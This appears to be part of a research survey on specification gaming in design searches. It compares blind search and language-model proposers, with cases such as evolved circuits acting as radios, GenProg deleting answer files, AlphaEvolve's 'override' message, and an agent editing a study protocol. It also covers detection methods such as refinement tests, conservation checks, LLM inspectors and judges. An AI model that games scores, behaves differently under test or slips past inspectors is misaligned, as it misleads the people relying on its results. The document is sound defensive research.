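An obvious response to exploits caused by a simulator's faults is to build each candidate and measure it. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes experiments that did this with electronic circuits. Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect components through a grid of electronic switches. A new circuit took less than a millisecond to set up, so the search could score real circuits instead of simulated ones.

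The aim was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, at 25,000 cycles per second. It had ten transistors to work with and no capacitors, which designers normally use to set the timing. The score was

$$\text{score} = a + k\cdot\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\cdot\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr)$$

where $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ its average frequency, and $k$ a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal. Below 60 cycles per second only $a$ counted, so that hum from the mains supply could not pass for oscillation.

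Layzell included the term $a$ because random circuits almost never oscillate. In preliminary runs he had rewarded only oscillation, and the search had nothing to build on, so he gave credit for any strong output, even noise.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Using an oscilloscope, Layzell found that some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, connected through an open switch. The radio signal was steady enough to score well over the two-millisecond measurement.

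The circuit was amplifying real transmissions from the computers, so the exploit did not rely on an error in simulated physics. Nobody had required the circuit to generate its own signal, which makes this a missing-rule exploit. The short measurement also mattered, because a longer one would have shown that the frequency fluctuated.

Other circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to earth through it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In many design problems, real hardware may offer more to exploit than a simulator does, because a simulator includes only the effects that somebody chose to model. For example, a simulated circuit can't pick up a radio signal unless the simulation includes radio waves.

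Bird and Layzell explain that the board allows different mappings from a candidate's genes to the switches, so these circuits may not have had exactly one gene per switch. Under any mapping, every candidate was a setting of the same switches, and the search could not add a component or rewrite the score.

### What a fixed parameter space can reach

With a direct encoding, an optimiser can in principle reach any combination of values the parameters allow. Limits on individual parameters exclude extreme values, such as a 20-metre lens, but they can't exclude a checkerboard pattern of densities, because each density is acceptable on its own. Excluding the checkerboard takes a rule about neighbouring elements, or a mesh on which the pattern can't occur.

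A direct search can't change something that has no parameter. A topology optimiser can't make a feature thinner than one element or alter the volume limit. A search over a fixed list of cache policy thresholds could produce a policy that bypasses writes, as Policy12 did, only if one of the thresholds allowed it.

How much protection this gives depends on the parameters. For example, a direct search over the corner coordinates of the solar panels could also have produced floating panels and slivers.

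The weights of a neural network are an intermediate case. Each weight has a fixed place in a formula, but together the weights control long sequences of actions, which can trigger any fault in the game, as happened in *Q\*bert*.

Extreme numbers can also crash the code that reads them. In a 1997 student competition in Texas, programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Lehman and colleagues report that one entry, an evolved neural network that could name extremely distant squares, learned to play such a square at the start of the game. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss.

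## Do language models exploit simulators differently?

Brenner and colleagues contrast their search, in which a language model edits source code, with classical evolutionary algorithms that mutate lists of parameters. The two methods differ in both the proposer and the encoding. The same is true of the cases so far, where nearly all the language models edited programs and most of the older optimisers adjusted numbers. Any difference in their exploits could therefore be due to either the proposer or the encoding.

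To separate the effect of the proposer from the effect of what it proposes, we need cases where blind search produces programs and cases where language models set parameters. Blind search means random mutation or a numerical optimiser, neither of which has any knowledge of code or engineering beyond what its designers built in.

### Creatures and programs evolved by blind search

Karl Sims's creatures, some of which fell over instead of walking, found a different exploit in water. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator first used the Euler method, which calculates motion in short time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each one. This works well for slow movements, but it adds energy to anything that moves back and forth quickly. For a weight on an ideal spring, each step multiplies the energy by

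$$1+(\omega h)^2$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of the oscillation in radians per second and $h$ is the length of the step in seconds. If $\omega h$ is 0.01, ten steps add only 0.1% to the energy. If it is 0.3, ten steps more than double it. Some of the creatures twitched small body parts very fast, and the energy from these errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. In the jumping trials, creatures knocked two of their own corners together in a way that set off a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air.

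Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used a longer time step for bodies with fewer cells. The bodies evolved to have only a few cells, and the time step became so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The physics engine then pushed the cells out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

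Both are model-error exploits, and both encodings were generative. A compact set of rules produced the bodies of Sims's creatures. Cheney's team described theirs as a "powerful generative encoding" in the title of their 2014 paper. It uses a small neural network that takes each cell's position and outputs its material. But the encoding may not have mattered much. A search that set every cell directly could also have found a body with few cells, and the twitching depended on how a creature moved as well as on its shape.

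The encoding matters more in program repair. GenProg, a tool that predates large language models, fixes faulty software by mutating its source code and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. The scores come from these tests instead of a simulator. For a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list is never out of order. Another experiment limited processor time to stop runaway programs, but GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

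A third experiment compared each program's output with the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. The missing files raised the other candidates' scores too, so the exploit spread without any copying.

Charles Ofria wanted to study how self-copying programs cope with frequent mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. Ofria then drew the test's inputs at random, as in the normal environment. In response,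 programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster outside it.

A program does not need to be sophisticated to behave differently under test. Ofria's programs did so without any model of the experiment. Mutation produced variants, and the test removed those that revealed their speed.

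In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied so much force that the number became too large to store and overflowed to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and the software got a perfect score.

In these cases, blind search exploited physics engines, test suites and files on disk, so such exploits don't require a language model. The cases don't show how often blind search finds them.

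### A stent with 1,650 parameters

There is much less evidence about language models that set parameters. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest example. It tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on the design of a magnesium stent, a tube of zigzag struts that holds a blood vessel open. A balloon expands the stent inside the vessel, and most of the strain falls on the stent's 60 bends, called crowns. The model could set about 1,650 values, such as the width of a strut or the size of a small bulge on one edge of a crown, each within a fixed range.

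Each design's score was the strain that only its six worst crowns exceeded, so lower was better. The expanded stent had to be about as wide inside as the original, shorten no more than the original did (within a small tolerance), and use no more metal. Each simulation took about two hours. In the main run, the model proposed 14 designs, and the best lowered the score by 32%.

Starostina and colleagues report no exploit in that run, although the score was open to an obvious one. It ignored the strain on the six worst crowns, so a search could have concentrated strain there. The winning design did not do this, and its most strained crown was under 37% less strain than the original's.

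They also checked an earlier design from the same model in a slower simulation of the whole deployment, including crimping, in which a machine squeezes the stent onto the balloon. The quick simulation left crimping out. The design's strain score was 25% below the original's in the quick simulation and 14% below in the slow one. The two simulations modelled different alloys, so the search may not explain all of the difference. Crimping this design took about 16% more force, and facing crowns touched when it was fully squeezed. No rule in the search covered either problem. They did not run this check on the main run's winner.

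The model came closer to an exploit in preliminary tests, where it proposed a design in a single reply. In two of the three replies where the part was identified as a stent, the model made it longer. The original stent is 38.74 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.4%, as it expands. A 41 mm stent that shortened by the same 1.33 mm would shorten by only 3.2%, with no benefit to the patient. Starostina and colleagues therefore set the limit on shortening in millimetres before the main run. A percentage limit would have allowed a missing-rule exploit, though the model's change may also have had a legitimate purpose, since longer struts reduce strain.

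Fourteen designs are also too few to show that a language model avoids exploits when it can only set parameters. If each design had an independent 0.5% chance of being an exploit, 14 designs would include at least one only 7% of the time. At 7.8%, the lower of the two exploit rates that Ishibashi and colleagues measured for programs written by a strong model, the chance would be 68%.

### When a parameter search stops being one

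The stent study also shows that the two encodings can overlap when a language model proposes the designs. The evaluator received a list of values, but from its third design on, GPT-6 Astra used short Python programs to set about 800 of them, and later about 1,200. The programs gave whole families of crowns the same shape, so most designs had only 27 to 40 independent choices.

That arrangement still protects the scoring code from the candidate, but it does not stop one decision from affecting hundreds of features.

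Tools can let a model act outside the encoding. In a smaller problem from the same study, several language models adjusted only four numbers but also had tools for reading and editing files. In one session, a second copy of the model reviewed the study's protocol and wrongly objected to a formula for the volume of metal. The first copy accepted the objection, edited the protocol and left the official study. This did not raise its score, so it was not an exploit, but a numerical optimiser that could only adjust the four numbers could not have done it.

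In another task, involving a flat plate with a hole in it, the models had Python and a fixed number of simulations. They could have got around the limit by writing their own simulator, but the instructions forbade this. Starostina and colleagues scanned 746 of the models' Python programs, read the 13 that looked suspicious and found that none broke the rule.

### Robots on a grid

*When Search Becomes Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Auto-Robotist, which designs soft robots in a two-dimensional simulator called EvoGym. It encodes each robot directly as a grid of 5 × 5 or 10 × 10 cells, where each cell is empty, rigid, soft, or one of two kinds of muscle. Each generation has 25 new robots, 15 from the language model GPT-5.5 and 10 from random mutation. The model also keeps written notes on which structures worked, such as a stiff frame around the muscles, and uses these notes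 in later proposals.

A genetic algorithm ran with the same simulator and the same number of robots as Auto-Robotist. On the small grid, Auto-Robotist had the better average on all seven tasks, though on four of them the lead was tiny (on walking, 9.55 against 9.54). The largest difference was in an object-carrying task on the larger grid, where Auto-Robotist scored 7.22 and the genetic algorithm 1.38.

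Wang and colleagues' study would suit a comparison of exploits, because both proposers used the same direct encoding, simulator and budget. But they report no exploits and no test for them. Their pictures show the winning robots keeping hold of the object, which is evidence against the crudest exploits. Pictures would be less likely to reveal that the simulated ground pushed back slightly too hard.

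### The four combinations

The table places the cases by proposer and encoding.

| | Direct encoding | Program or other generative encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search | Checkerboards; the radio; the *Q\*bert* and learned-game exploits; probably the 20-metre lens and the carbon atoms at one point | Falling and twitching creatures; vibrating soft robots; GenProg's empty lists, sleeping programs and deleted files; Ofria's self-copying programs; the aircraft brakes |
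| Language model | The lengthened stent, caught before the main run; none reported for Auto-Robotist | Floating panels and slivers; Policy12; the load balancer, Cloudcast and Prism; circle packing; AlphaEvolve's mathematical exploits and false list lengths |

Some placements are debatable. *Q\*bert* is on the left, although neural network weights are an intermediate case. The five-in-a-row player that crashed its opponents is intermediate too.

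Model-error and missing-rule exploits occur with both encodings. The scoring-code exploits are nearly all on the right, for both proposers, as one would expect if running a candidate's code creates the opportunity for them. The lower left is almost empty, but this is weak evidence about language models because few people have run such searches, the stent search was very short, and nobody checked the robots for exploits.

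### Comparisons on a shared simulator

Starostina and colleagues directly compared four language models with Tosca, an industrial program that improves shapes by moving points on their surface. They used the plate with a hole, an example that comes with Tosca, where the aim is to lower the highest stress at the edge of the hole. Tosca's own mesh has only 16 elements along a quarter of that edge, which makes its stress readings too low. They ran Tosca and the language models on this coarse mesh, then re-scored the results on a finer one with 96 elements.

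| Design | How far the coarse mesh understated the stress |
|---|---|
| Original round hole | 5% |
| Best designs by language models | 4% to 10% |
| Tosca's best design | 13% |

The figure for the round hole, which comes from the study's two stress readings of 162.3 and 171.6 megapascals, shows the error before any optimisation. Some of the language models' designs gained nothing from the fault beyond this error, while Tosca's gained about eight percentage points. Tosca had made a sharp step in the edge that 16 elements could not resolve. Its design was still a large improvement on the round hole, so the fault inflated a real gain.

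In this case, the numerical optimiser exploited the simulator more than the language models did, but Starostina and colleagues acknowledge that the two were not compared on equal terms. The language models had been told that their designs would be judged on a finer mesh, and one explicitly corrected for this. They also shaped the hole with smooth bumps, which made a sharp step hard to produce, while Tosca moved 17 points along the edge separately.

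In a cleaner comparison, language models and conventional optimisers each had 12 simulations per run to set four parameters of a single stent crown. The limits on how far the crown had to open and how much it could shorten each allowed a tolerance of 0.001 mm. Ten language-model sessions improved on the starting design, but in five of them every improved design relied on that tolerance. The same was true of five of the seven successful runs by conventional optimisers. The rules allowed the tolerance, so using it was not an exploit, but both kinds of proposer pushed designs up to whatever limit was enforced.

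When Starostina and colleagues re-scored the crowns on a finer mesh, the language models' improvements changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The improvements from Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of earlier scores to choose each design, changed by at most 1.8 points. One result from COBYLA, a simpler optimiser, fell from 4.8% to 0.4%. Each run had 12 simulations, so all of these methods would probably have missed a rare fault in the simulator.

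### What knowledge of code and physics changes

A language model's training could make exploits more or less likely. The model might recognise a weakness in a simulator because it has read similar code. It might also prefer designs that resemble real ones, and so avoid the unusual designs where simulators fail.

The stent study offers a little evidence for the second possibility. In the simulation, three fixed points keep the stent from sliding, and they put artificial strain on the crowns next to them. A real stent has no such points. When Starostina and colleagues told the model what the numbers meant, its single reply proposed thinner struts of even width, which lowered the score by 7.5%. When they sent the same numbers with neutral labels such as "p1" and "units", the model moved a link away from a crown next to one of the fixed points. That change was a response to a quirk of the simulation.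 It brought no gain and increased shortening by 66%. Repeating the original request produced the same sensible change, but they ran the version with neutral labels only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

Some other exploits depended on knowledge. Random mutation of text would practically never produce the "critical system override" message that AlphaEvolve's program sent to the three guards. The list with a false length needed a new type of object, which GenProg would be unlikely to build because it mostly rearranges statements already in a program.

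Capability may matter too, since the suspected exploits in the circle-packing runs of Ishibashi and colleagues all came from the stronger model. If stronger models write more exploits, design loops that use them need better evaluators. But the smaller model may have just been worse at writing unusual programs of any kind.

Dharna and colleagues argue that large models trained on internet data can "supercharge existing failure modes". In one of their cases, an agent playing NetHack sought out hallucinogenic drugs inside the game because the hallucinations made it appear to have succeeded. Part of the agent's reward came from a language model's judgements of what was happening. The agent found the trick by trial and error through reinforcement learning, and the language model did not play the game or write the exploit. A reward from a language model can help an agent explore further into a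 complicated game, where there are more faults to find, so the case is indirect evidence that a stronger search reaches new exploits. It does not show that a language model would exploit a design simulator more often than random mutation would.

### Whether programs spread a fault further

When a program generates the design, a single edit can repeat a fault throughout it. For example, the toy shadow test counts a stack of ten square solar panels as fully lit. If a variable called `gap` sets the spacing, changing it from 0.5 m to 0.0001 m puts all ten panels within the test's blind spot. With a direct encoding and two triangles per panel, the search has to change the heights of 54 corners to move nine panels close to the tenth.

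However, a direct search may not have to move all the panels at once. Moving just one panel to within 1 mm of another adds a panel's worth of false power, so the search can build the stack one panel at a time. In checkerboards, the optimiser repeats the same fault across thousands of separate numbers because it adjusts them all together. A program makes repetition easy for a proposer that changes one thing at a time, but other methods can also repeat a fault.

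ArchAgent gives a clearer example of what a direct encoding rules out. Suppose its starting policy decided when to leave a block out of the cache like this:

```
if block.type != WRITE and predicted_reuse > limit:
    return BYPASS
```

A genetic algorithm that tuned `limit` could change how many blocks the policy leaves out, but no value of `limit` would make it leave out a write. A search has to remove the condition `block.type != WRITE` to reach the exploit in Policy12.

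Random mutation could also remove a condition. If a program had 300 pieces that a mutation could delete, random deletion would have about a 63% chance of hitting this one within 300 tries. Blind search would struggle with everything else, since most random changes to a long C++ program stop it from working. A language model wastes fewer attempts on broken code, which leaves more attempts for finding both improvements and exploits.

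Gupta and colleagues ran one search over parameters alone. They had the system tune the parameters of a policy that ArchAgent had already written, separately for each benchmark, which raised the policy's average gain over the previous best policy to 2.4%. The write exploit came from a search that could also rewrite the policy's logic. This fits the idea that the encoding determines which exploits are possible, but it doesn't test that idea, because the two searches also had different starting points and aims.

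### The earlier search for solar panels

In 2010 Myers, Bernardi and Grossman used a genetic algorithm to design three-dimensional solar cells, and Bernardi's 2012 study followed that work. The 2010 search looks like a natural control for the floating panels and slivers because it worked on the same kind of structure. If it also produced them, the language model is unlikely to be the cause.

Brenner and colleagues use the 2012 cube as a benchmark, but they do not compare the exploits they report with the results of the genetic search. A genetic algorithm working on the triangles' coordinates could in principle lift a panel off the ground by increasing three of them.

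If the older search produced no floating panels, that result would be harder to interpret, because the reason might be the proposer, the encoding, a smaller budget or a rule about which shapes were allowed. The simulators also differed, since Brenner and colleagues corrected errors in the code and changed how it treats panels that collect light on only one side. A fair test would run a genetic algorithm on their unpatched code.

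### Whether readable code helps

People can read a program, so an exploit in one should be easier to explain than an exploit encoded in a thousand numbers. Lehman and colleagues describe an example in which Babak Hodjat's system evolved rules for a multiplexer, a circuit that forwards one of several input signals. The system found a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The team suspected a bug and tested every case, but the solution was correct. Reading the rules showed that they relied on the order in which the software evaluated them, so some of the logic didn't have to be written down. No language model was involved, so the advantage comes from expressing solutions as readable rules.

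Language models don't always write clear programs, either. Some of ArchAgent's policies were complex and hard to understand, and Gupta and colleagues began to lower the scores of longer ones.

Other exploits, such as a checkerboard or a floating panel, are easier to spot in a picture of the design than in its code. The code for the panel might contain only a loop and a height. Reading the code helps most when the exploit is in how the code behaves, as with a missing condition or a deleted file.

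### An experiment that would separate the two factors

None of these studies varies both the proposer and the encoding while counting exploits, and no such experiment seems to have been published. Running one would not be especially expensive. The solar panel problem would be a good test case because its simulator is fairly simple and has known faults.

The experiment needs four searches: random mutation of the triangles' coordinates, a language model that edits the coordinates, random mutation of a program that draws the triangles, and a language model that edits such a program. All four should start from the same design and use the same simulator, constraints, number of simulations and rule for choosing parents. The random program edits should follow the programming language's grammar, or most of the resulting programs wouldn't run. The language model that edits coordinates should not have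 access to Python, or it could write a program to produce the numbers, as GPT-6 Astra did with the stent.

The researchers should change the simulator's faults before they begin, because a recent model may have read about levitating panels and thin gaps, and its success would then partly reflect memory. They should also plant different kinds of faults, such as a gap that the shadow test misses and the lack of a rule about support. They should count exploits of the scoring code separately, since designs submitted as coordinates offer almost no way to exploit that code.

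A corrected simulator would rescore the winning designs, and engineers would inspect drawings of them without knowing which search had produced each one. The engineers should not see the source code, because it would reveal which search was used. The main results would be how often an exploit finished first, how many simulations ran before it appeared, and how much of its score was lost after correction.

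With 20 runs of each search, a standard test would detect a large difference about four times in five, such as exploits being the top-scoring designs in 30% of runs in one search and 70% in another. At 200 simulations per run, the whole experiment would need 16,000 simulations. If the encoding is mainly responsible, both program searches should produce more exploits than both coordinate searches. If the language model's knowledge is mainly responsible, its two searches should produce either more exploits than the two random ones or fewer.

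A smaller version of this test is already half done. Auto-Robotist and its genetic algorithm baseline use the same direct encoding, simulator and budget, and the code is public. Rerunning the winning robots from both searches with a shorter time step would show which search's scores fall further.

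## How exploits are detected

A refinement test reruns a design with a shorter time step, and needs only the design and a simulator with adjustable steps. As the steps shrink, the simulation gets closer to the physics it models, so a legitimate score converges, while a score that depends on the gaps between steps usually drops.

### Finer steps

The toy shadow test for solar panels shows both outcomes. It checks only the centre of each cell and ignores anything within 1 mm above it. The table gives the area, in square metres, that the test counts as sunlit for three invented arrangements under a vertical sun. Each actually catches one square metre of sunlight. The honest design is a panel 632 mm wide, half a metre above a panel one metre wide. The other two are the nine slats lying over a panel and the stack of ten panels 0.1 mm apart.

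| Cell width | Honest design | Slats | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 1.03 | 1.81 | 10 |
| 50 mm | 0.98 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 25 mm | 1.01 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 5 mm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |

Halving the cell width cuts the slats' score in half, but the stack's score is false at every cell width because of the 1 mm tolerance.

Shorter time steps expose exploits in the same way. In the Euler method that Karl Sims's twitching creatures exploited, the energy of a fast oscillation with $\omega h = 0.3$ grows by a factor of 2.4 over ten steps. If the same period is divided into a hundred steps, the energy grows by only 9%.

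Scores of designs that don't exploit the simulator also shift a little under refinement, so the test needs a baseline. The simplest way to get one is to refine a few ordinary designs and measure how far their scores shift. The plain round hole provides such a baseline in the plate problem that Starostina and colleagues studied.

Halving the cell width quadruples the number of cells, so going from 100 mm to 5 mm takes 400 times as many rays. That is practical for one winner but not for every candidate in a search. Brenner and colleagues do not report rescoring their solar designs on a finer grid. Their best design beats the open cube by 2.9%, which is about as much as the honest design's score in the table changes when it is rescored.

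Refining the mesh does not catch any exploit that depends on a rule missing from the simulator. The score of a floating panel converges just as well as the score of a panel on a wall. A processor simulation has no mesh to refine, but it can run for longer. When Gupta and colleagues rescored cache policies on longer runs, some of the gains from the short runs did not carry over. Policy12, which made writes vanish, could have passed this test because writes vanish in long runs too.

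### A second simulator

Scoring the winning design again in a second simulator can reveal an exploit, because a simulator written by different people will often lack the first one's faults. Two good simulators seldom agree exactly, so the winner's drop in score should be compared with the usual drop. If ordinary designs score 5% to 8% lower in the second simulator and the winner scores 45% lower, the winner probably depends on something peculiar to the first simulator.

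The test fails when the simulators share the fault. Brenner and colleagues built theirs from the code of the 2012 study, so rescoring a design in the original code might repeat the shadow error. Separately written simulators can also leave out the same things. Two ray tracers that ignore wiring losses will both overrate a design that would lose much of its power in the wiring, and neither will flag a panel that has no support.

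A candidate is easy to move between simulators if it is a list of coordinates, but harder if it is a program. A cache policy for ChampSim is C++ code written for that simulator's functions. To run Policy12 on a circuit-level model, someone would have to rewrite it as hardware and decide where a bypassed write goes. Making that decision might expose the exploit, but if they simply sent the write to memory, they would remove the fault without noticing it.

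### Small changes to the design

A perturbation test moves the parts of a design slightly and scores it again. If all nine slats in the toy example move sideways by 10 mm, they cover nine of the ten rows of cell centres, and the score falls from 1.81 to 0.91. The design that does not exploit the simulator keeps its score of 1.03 when its upper panel moves by the same amount.

The stack still scores 10 when moved sideways. But if each panel moves up or down by a random distance of up to 10 mm, most end up more than 1 mm below the top one, and the average score drops to about 1.5. Perturbation therefore detects the exploit that refinement missed, as long as the test changes heights as well as horizontal positions.

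Legitimate designs can also fail a perturbation test, since a lens or a tuned antenna can lose much of its performance after a small shift. Setting the perturbation to the manufacturing tolerance mostly solves this problem, because a design that fails at that size would also fail when built. Exploits that rely on a rule missing from the simulator mostly pass the test. A floating panel still floats after moving 10 mm, and Policy12 would still not keep its writes after small changes to its thresholds.

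### Conservation checks

Some quantities have limits that no design can exceed. A structure can't absorb more direct sunlight than would pass through its shadow, measured on a plane that faces the sun. For a box with a roof area $A_{\text{roof}}$ and one side of area $A_{\text{side}}$ squarely facing the sun at an elevation $\alpha$, that shadow has the area

$$A_{\text{roof}}\sin\alpha + A_{\text{side}}\cos\alpha$$

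When the sun is 20° above the horizon, a box 20 m by 20 m by 10 m presents 325 m² to it, 137 m² from the roof and 188 m² from the side. A flat plate covering the roof presents only the 137 m², so nothing inside the box can catch more than 2.4 times as much light as the plate at that moment. At noon, when the sun is at 71°, the limit is only 1.2 times.

These limits apply to light, not electricity. The optical formulas that Brenner and colleagues use imply that the flat plate reflects about a quarter of the light arriving at 20°. A structure that absorbed all the light could therefore produce 3.2 times the plate's power at that moment without violating any physical law.

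The same formulas give a limit on the energy a design can collect over the whole of 21 June. For a box 20 m high, the height in the study's prompt, the limit is about 2.6 times the energy of the flat plate. The best design after the patches reached 2.3 times, or nine-tenths of the limit, and this would explain why a much larger panel allowance did not help.

A floating panel can pass this check because the light it collects is real. But the floating designs in the first search scored about 4, well above the limit. Unless that search used a larger box or a different baseline, the simulator must also have missed shadows, or the designs must have reached outside the box.

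A stricter version uses the structure's shadow instead of the box. A short program can draw every panel in one colour, viewed from the sun's direction, and measure the coloured area. This doesn't involve the ray tracer's shadow test, so a fault there can't affect the result. The slats and the stack each have a shadow of one square metre, but the simulator credits them with 1.81 and 10, so both fail. The check still misses smaller errors. If a design absorbs 70% of the light it intercepts, the simulator could credit it with 40% more than it produces and it would still pass.

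Circle packing has a similar limit. The total area of 26 circles packed in a unit square cannot exceed 1, so the sum of their radii cannot exceed $\sqrt{26/\pi}$, or about 2.88. Checking scores against this limit would catch the false scores of more than ten billion, but it would miss an exploit that scored 2.7, even though the best valid packings reach only about 2.64.

A simulator can check whether a cache loses data by keeping a list of modified blocks that have not reached main memory. It adds a block's address when the second-level cache passes the block down and removes the address when main memory receives the block. Every block on the list should be in the last-level cache or on its way to memory. If a block is in neither place, its data has been lost. This check needs only addresses, which ChampSim has, and would have exposed Policy12. It would not catch a policy that keeps all its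 data but exceeds its storage limit.

Similar bookkeeping would have caught several other exploits. It would check that every token entering a load balancer reaches an expert, that every byte leaving one cloud provider arrives at the other, and that a simulated creature gains no more energy than its muscles supply.

### Checks on a running program

When the candidate is a program, the evaluator can also test how it behaves. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends running each program twice on the same input and comparing the outputs, checking that the code outside the editable part has not changed, and treating a run that finishes in microseconds as a sign that the answer is probably hard-coded.

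Running a program twice on the same input can reveal whether it relies on chance or hidden memory. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, encountered a related problem when using AlphaEvolve to search for a measure of how complicated a geometric shape is. A fixed simulator simplified each shape step by step, and a good measure had to fall along the way. Some early candidates used information that changed with time, such as a count of certain objects created so far. A function that returned minus that count would fall regardless of the shape. Bérczi then restricted the function's inputs and required identical outputs for identical inputs. Both requirements were necessary, because a function that receives the count as an input gives the same answer when run twice and passes the repeat test.

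None of these checks catches a fault in the simulator. Policy12, for example, would pass them all because it would behave identically on every run, take a normal amount of time and leave the rest of the code unchanged. The timing check can also flag a legitimate program if its threshold is too strict. ShinkaEvolve's load balancer ran about 460 times as fast as the program it started from, and a speed-up of that size could be mistaken for a hard-coded answer.

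### A second model that reads the code

Vesper, the circle-packing system that Ishibashi and colleagues built, uses a separate session with a cheaper model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, as an inspector. The inspector reads each candidate's code after the evaluator has scored it and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents.

Ishibashi and colleagues ran the search with and without this inspector, on the same budget of 40 million tokens. In the table, "history" means the proposer could look up earlier attempts in a database. The scores from uninspected runs exclude everything above 3, and each candidate count is an average of two runs.

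| Proposer | Best score, inspected | Best score, uninspected | Candidates, inspected | Candidates, uninspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 338 | 452 |
| Strong model with history | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 568 | 742 |
| Small model | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 101 | 110 |
| Small model with history | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 87 | 90 |

The inspector did not raise the best valid score in any row. Ishibashi and colleagues' claim that inspection improved the strong model's results holds only if false scores count against the uninspected runs. The strong model produced about a quarter fewer candidates with inspection. The researchers also attribute the small model's lower scores to inspection overhead, but that model produced at most nine fewer candidates, and with two runs per row the difference could be chance.

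The inspector prevented impossible scores from winning, which had happened in the uninspected runs with the strong model. In circle packing, a fixed limit on the score does the same without an inspector. An inspector would be more useful in a design problem where nobody knows the maximum score.

Without error rates for the inspector, nobody can tell how many exploits it missed or how many of the programs it flagged were legitimate. It flagged more than twice the share of the strong model's programs when the model had the history of earlier attempts. This might mean that proposers learn exploits from that history, but it could also reflect chance or an inspector that flags programs too readily.

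### Language-model judges and held-out tests

Better figures exist for ordinary programming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems in a setting that made cheating easy. Each agent could edit everything in its folder, which contained the problem, a file for its solution, some of the test cases and the script that ran them. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem.

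The study compared two main ways of finding exploits. In the first, a language-model judge read each problem and the final program, then classified the program as an exploit, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A heuristic was a shortcut that works for many inputs, such as always returning 0 for large ones. The second used held-out tests to flag any program that passed the visible cases but failed a hidden one. A third check looked for edits to the test files. People then reviewed 27 suspicious cases.

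The judges did well on the 145 problems with sound tests. GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no known errors, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program, and GPT-3.5, a much older model, missed four exploits. The other nine problems had tests that were faulty or rejected some correct answers. On those, GPT-5 wrongly flagged two programs and missed two exploits, though most of these cases were debatable. The whole comparison covered 308 programs and included only 12 exploits, too few to rank the better judges.

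The held-out tests were less reliable. They flagged 14 programs: seven exploits, three heuristics and four genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristics passed every test. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests added little to the judges but could serve as a first filter that takes little compute.

These results may not carry over to design loops. A contest program is short, and its typical exploits, such as reading the answers from a file, are visible in the code. A floating panel is an exploit because it lacks a support, but the program that draws it may look ordinary. To catch it, a judge would have to know what the simulator leaves out. Gabor and colleagues note that judges did much worse on large software projects than on contest problems in another benchmark.

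Held-out tests, which in a design loop would be other days of sunlight or other benchmark programs, would reveal a design that fits only the cases used in the search. They would not reveal one that exploits a fault in the simulator, because the fault is present in every case. Policy12, for example, would lose writes on a new benchmark too.

The loop also selects for exploits that the judge misses. If a judge catches 95% of exploits, the remaining 5% keep their high scores and become parents, and their offspring probably contain the same trick in the same deceptive form. The agents in *EvilGenie* submitted their programs once, with no such selection, so the error rates it reports may be lower than those in a long search.

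### Reading the search history

A saved history contains every program, its parent and its score, so reviewers can look for sudden jumps in score. A jump is a good place to start reading but poor evidence of an exploit. Pelleriti and colleagues found that legitimate searches also usually make a large gain followed by a long flat stretch. In one of their runs, an edit that added a ready-made optimisation library raised the score by 0.991.

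Another jump in the data, after an edit that replaced a full sort with a partial one, was about $9.2\times10^{18}$. This is almost exactly $2^{63}$, the limit of signed 64-bit integers. The parent had probably failed and received a placeholder score, so the jump is weak evidence of how good the edit was.

To find which part of an edit produced a gain, an engineer can run an ablation, undoing one change at a time and rescoring the program. If restoring the protection for writes in Policy12 removed its lead, the lead would have to come from the bypassed writes, and the engineer could then ask why dropping them should help. Ablation doesn't show whether a gain is legitimate, and it can mislead when changes depend on one another. In Policy31, the legitimate winner, two of the four new mechanisms helped only when all the others were active.

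Pelleriti and colleagues used a dataset of saved searches, EvoTrace, and a program, EvoReplay, that can restart a search from any point. At each of 36 points, they sent the language model the original prompt ten more times. The programs it returned almost always ran but almost never matched the original. Even so, the typical replay recovered 76% of the original score.

This figure can overstate how well the replays did, because the parent already had part of the score. In one case the replays reached 96%, but Pelleriti and colleagues label the pattern "parent-revert", which suggests that the replays had mostly fallen back to the parent's level. The share of the gain over the parent that a replay recovers would be more informative.

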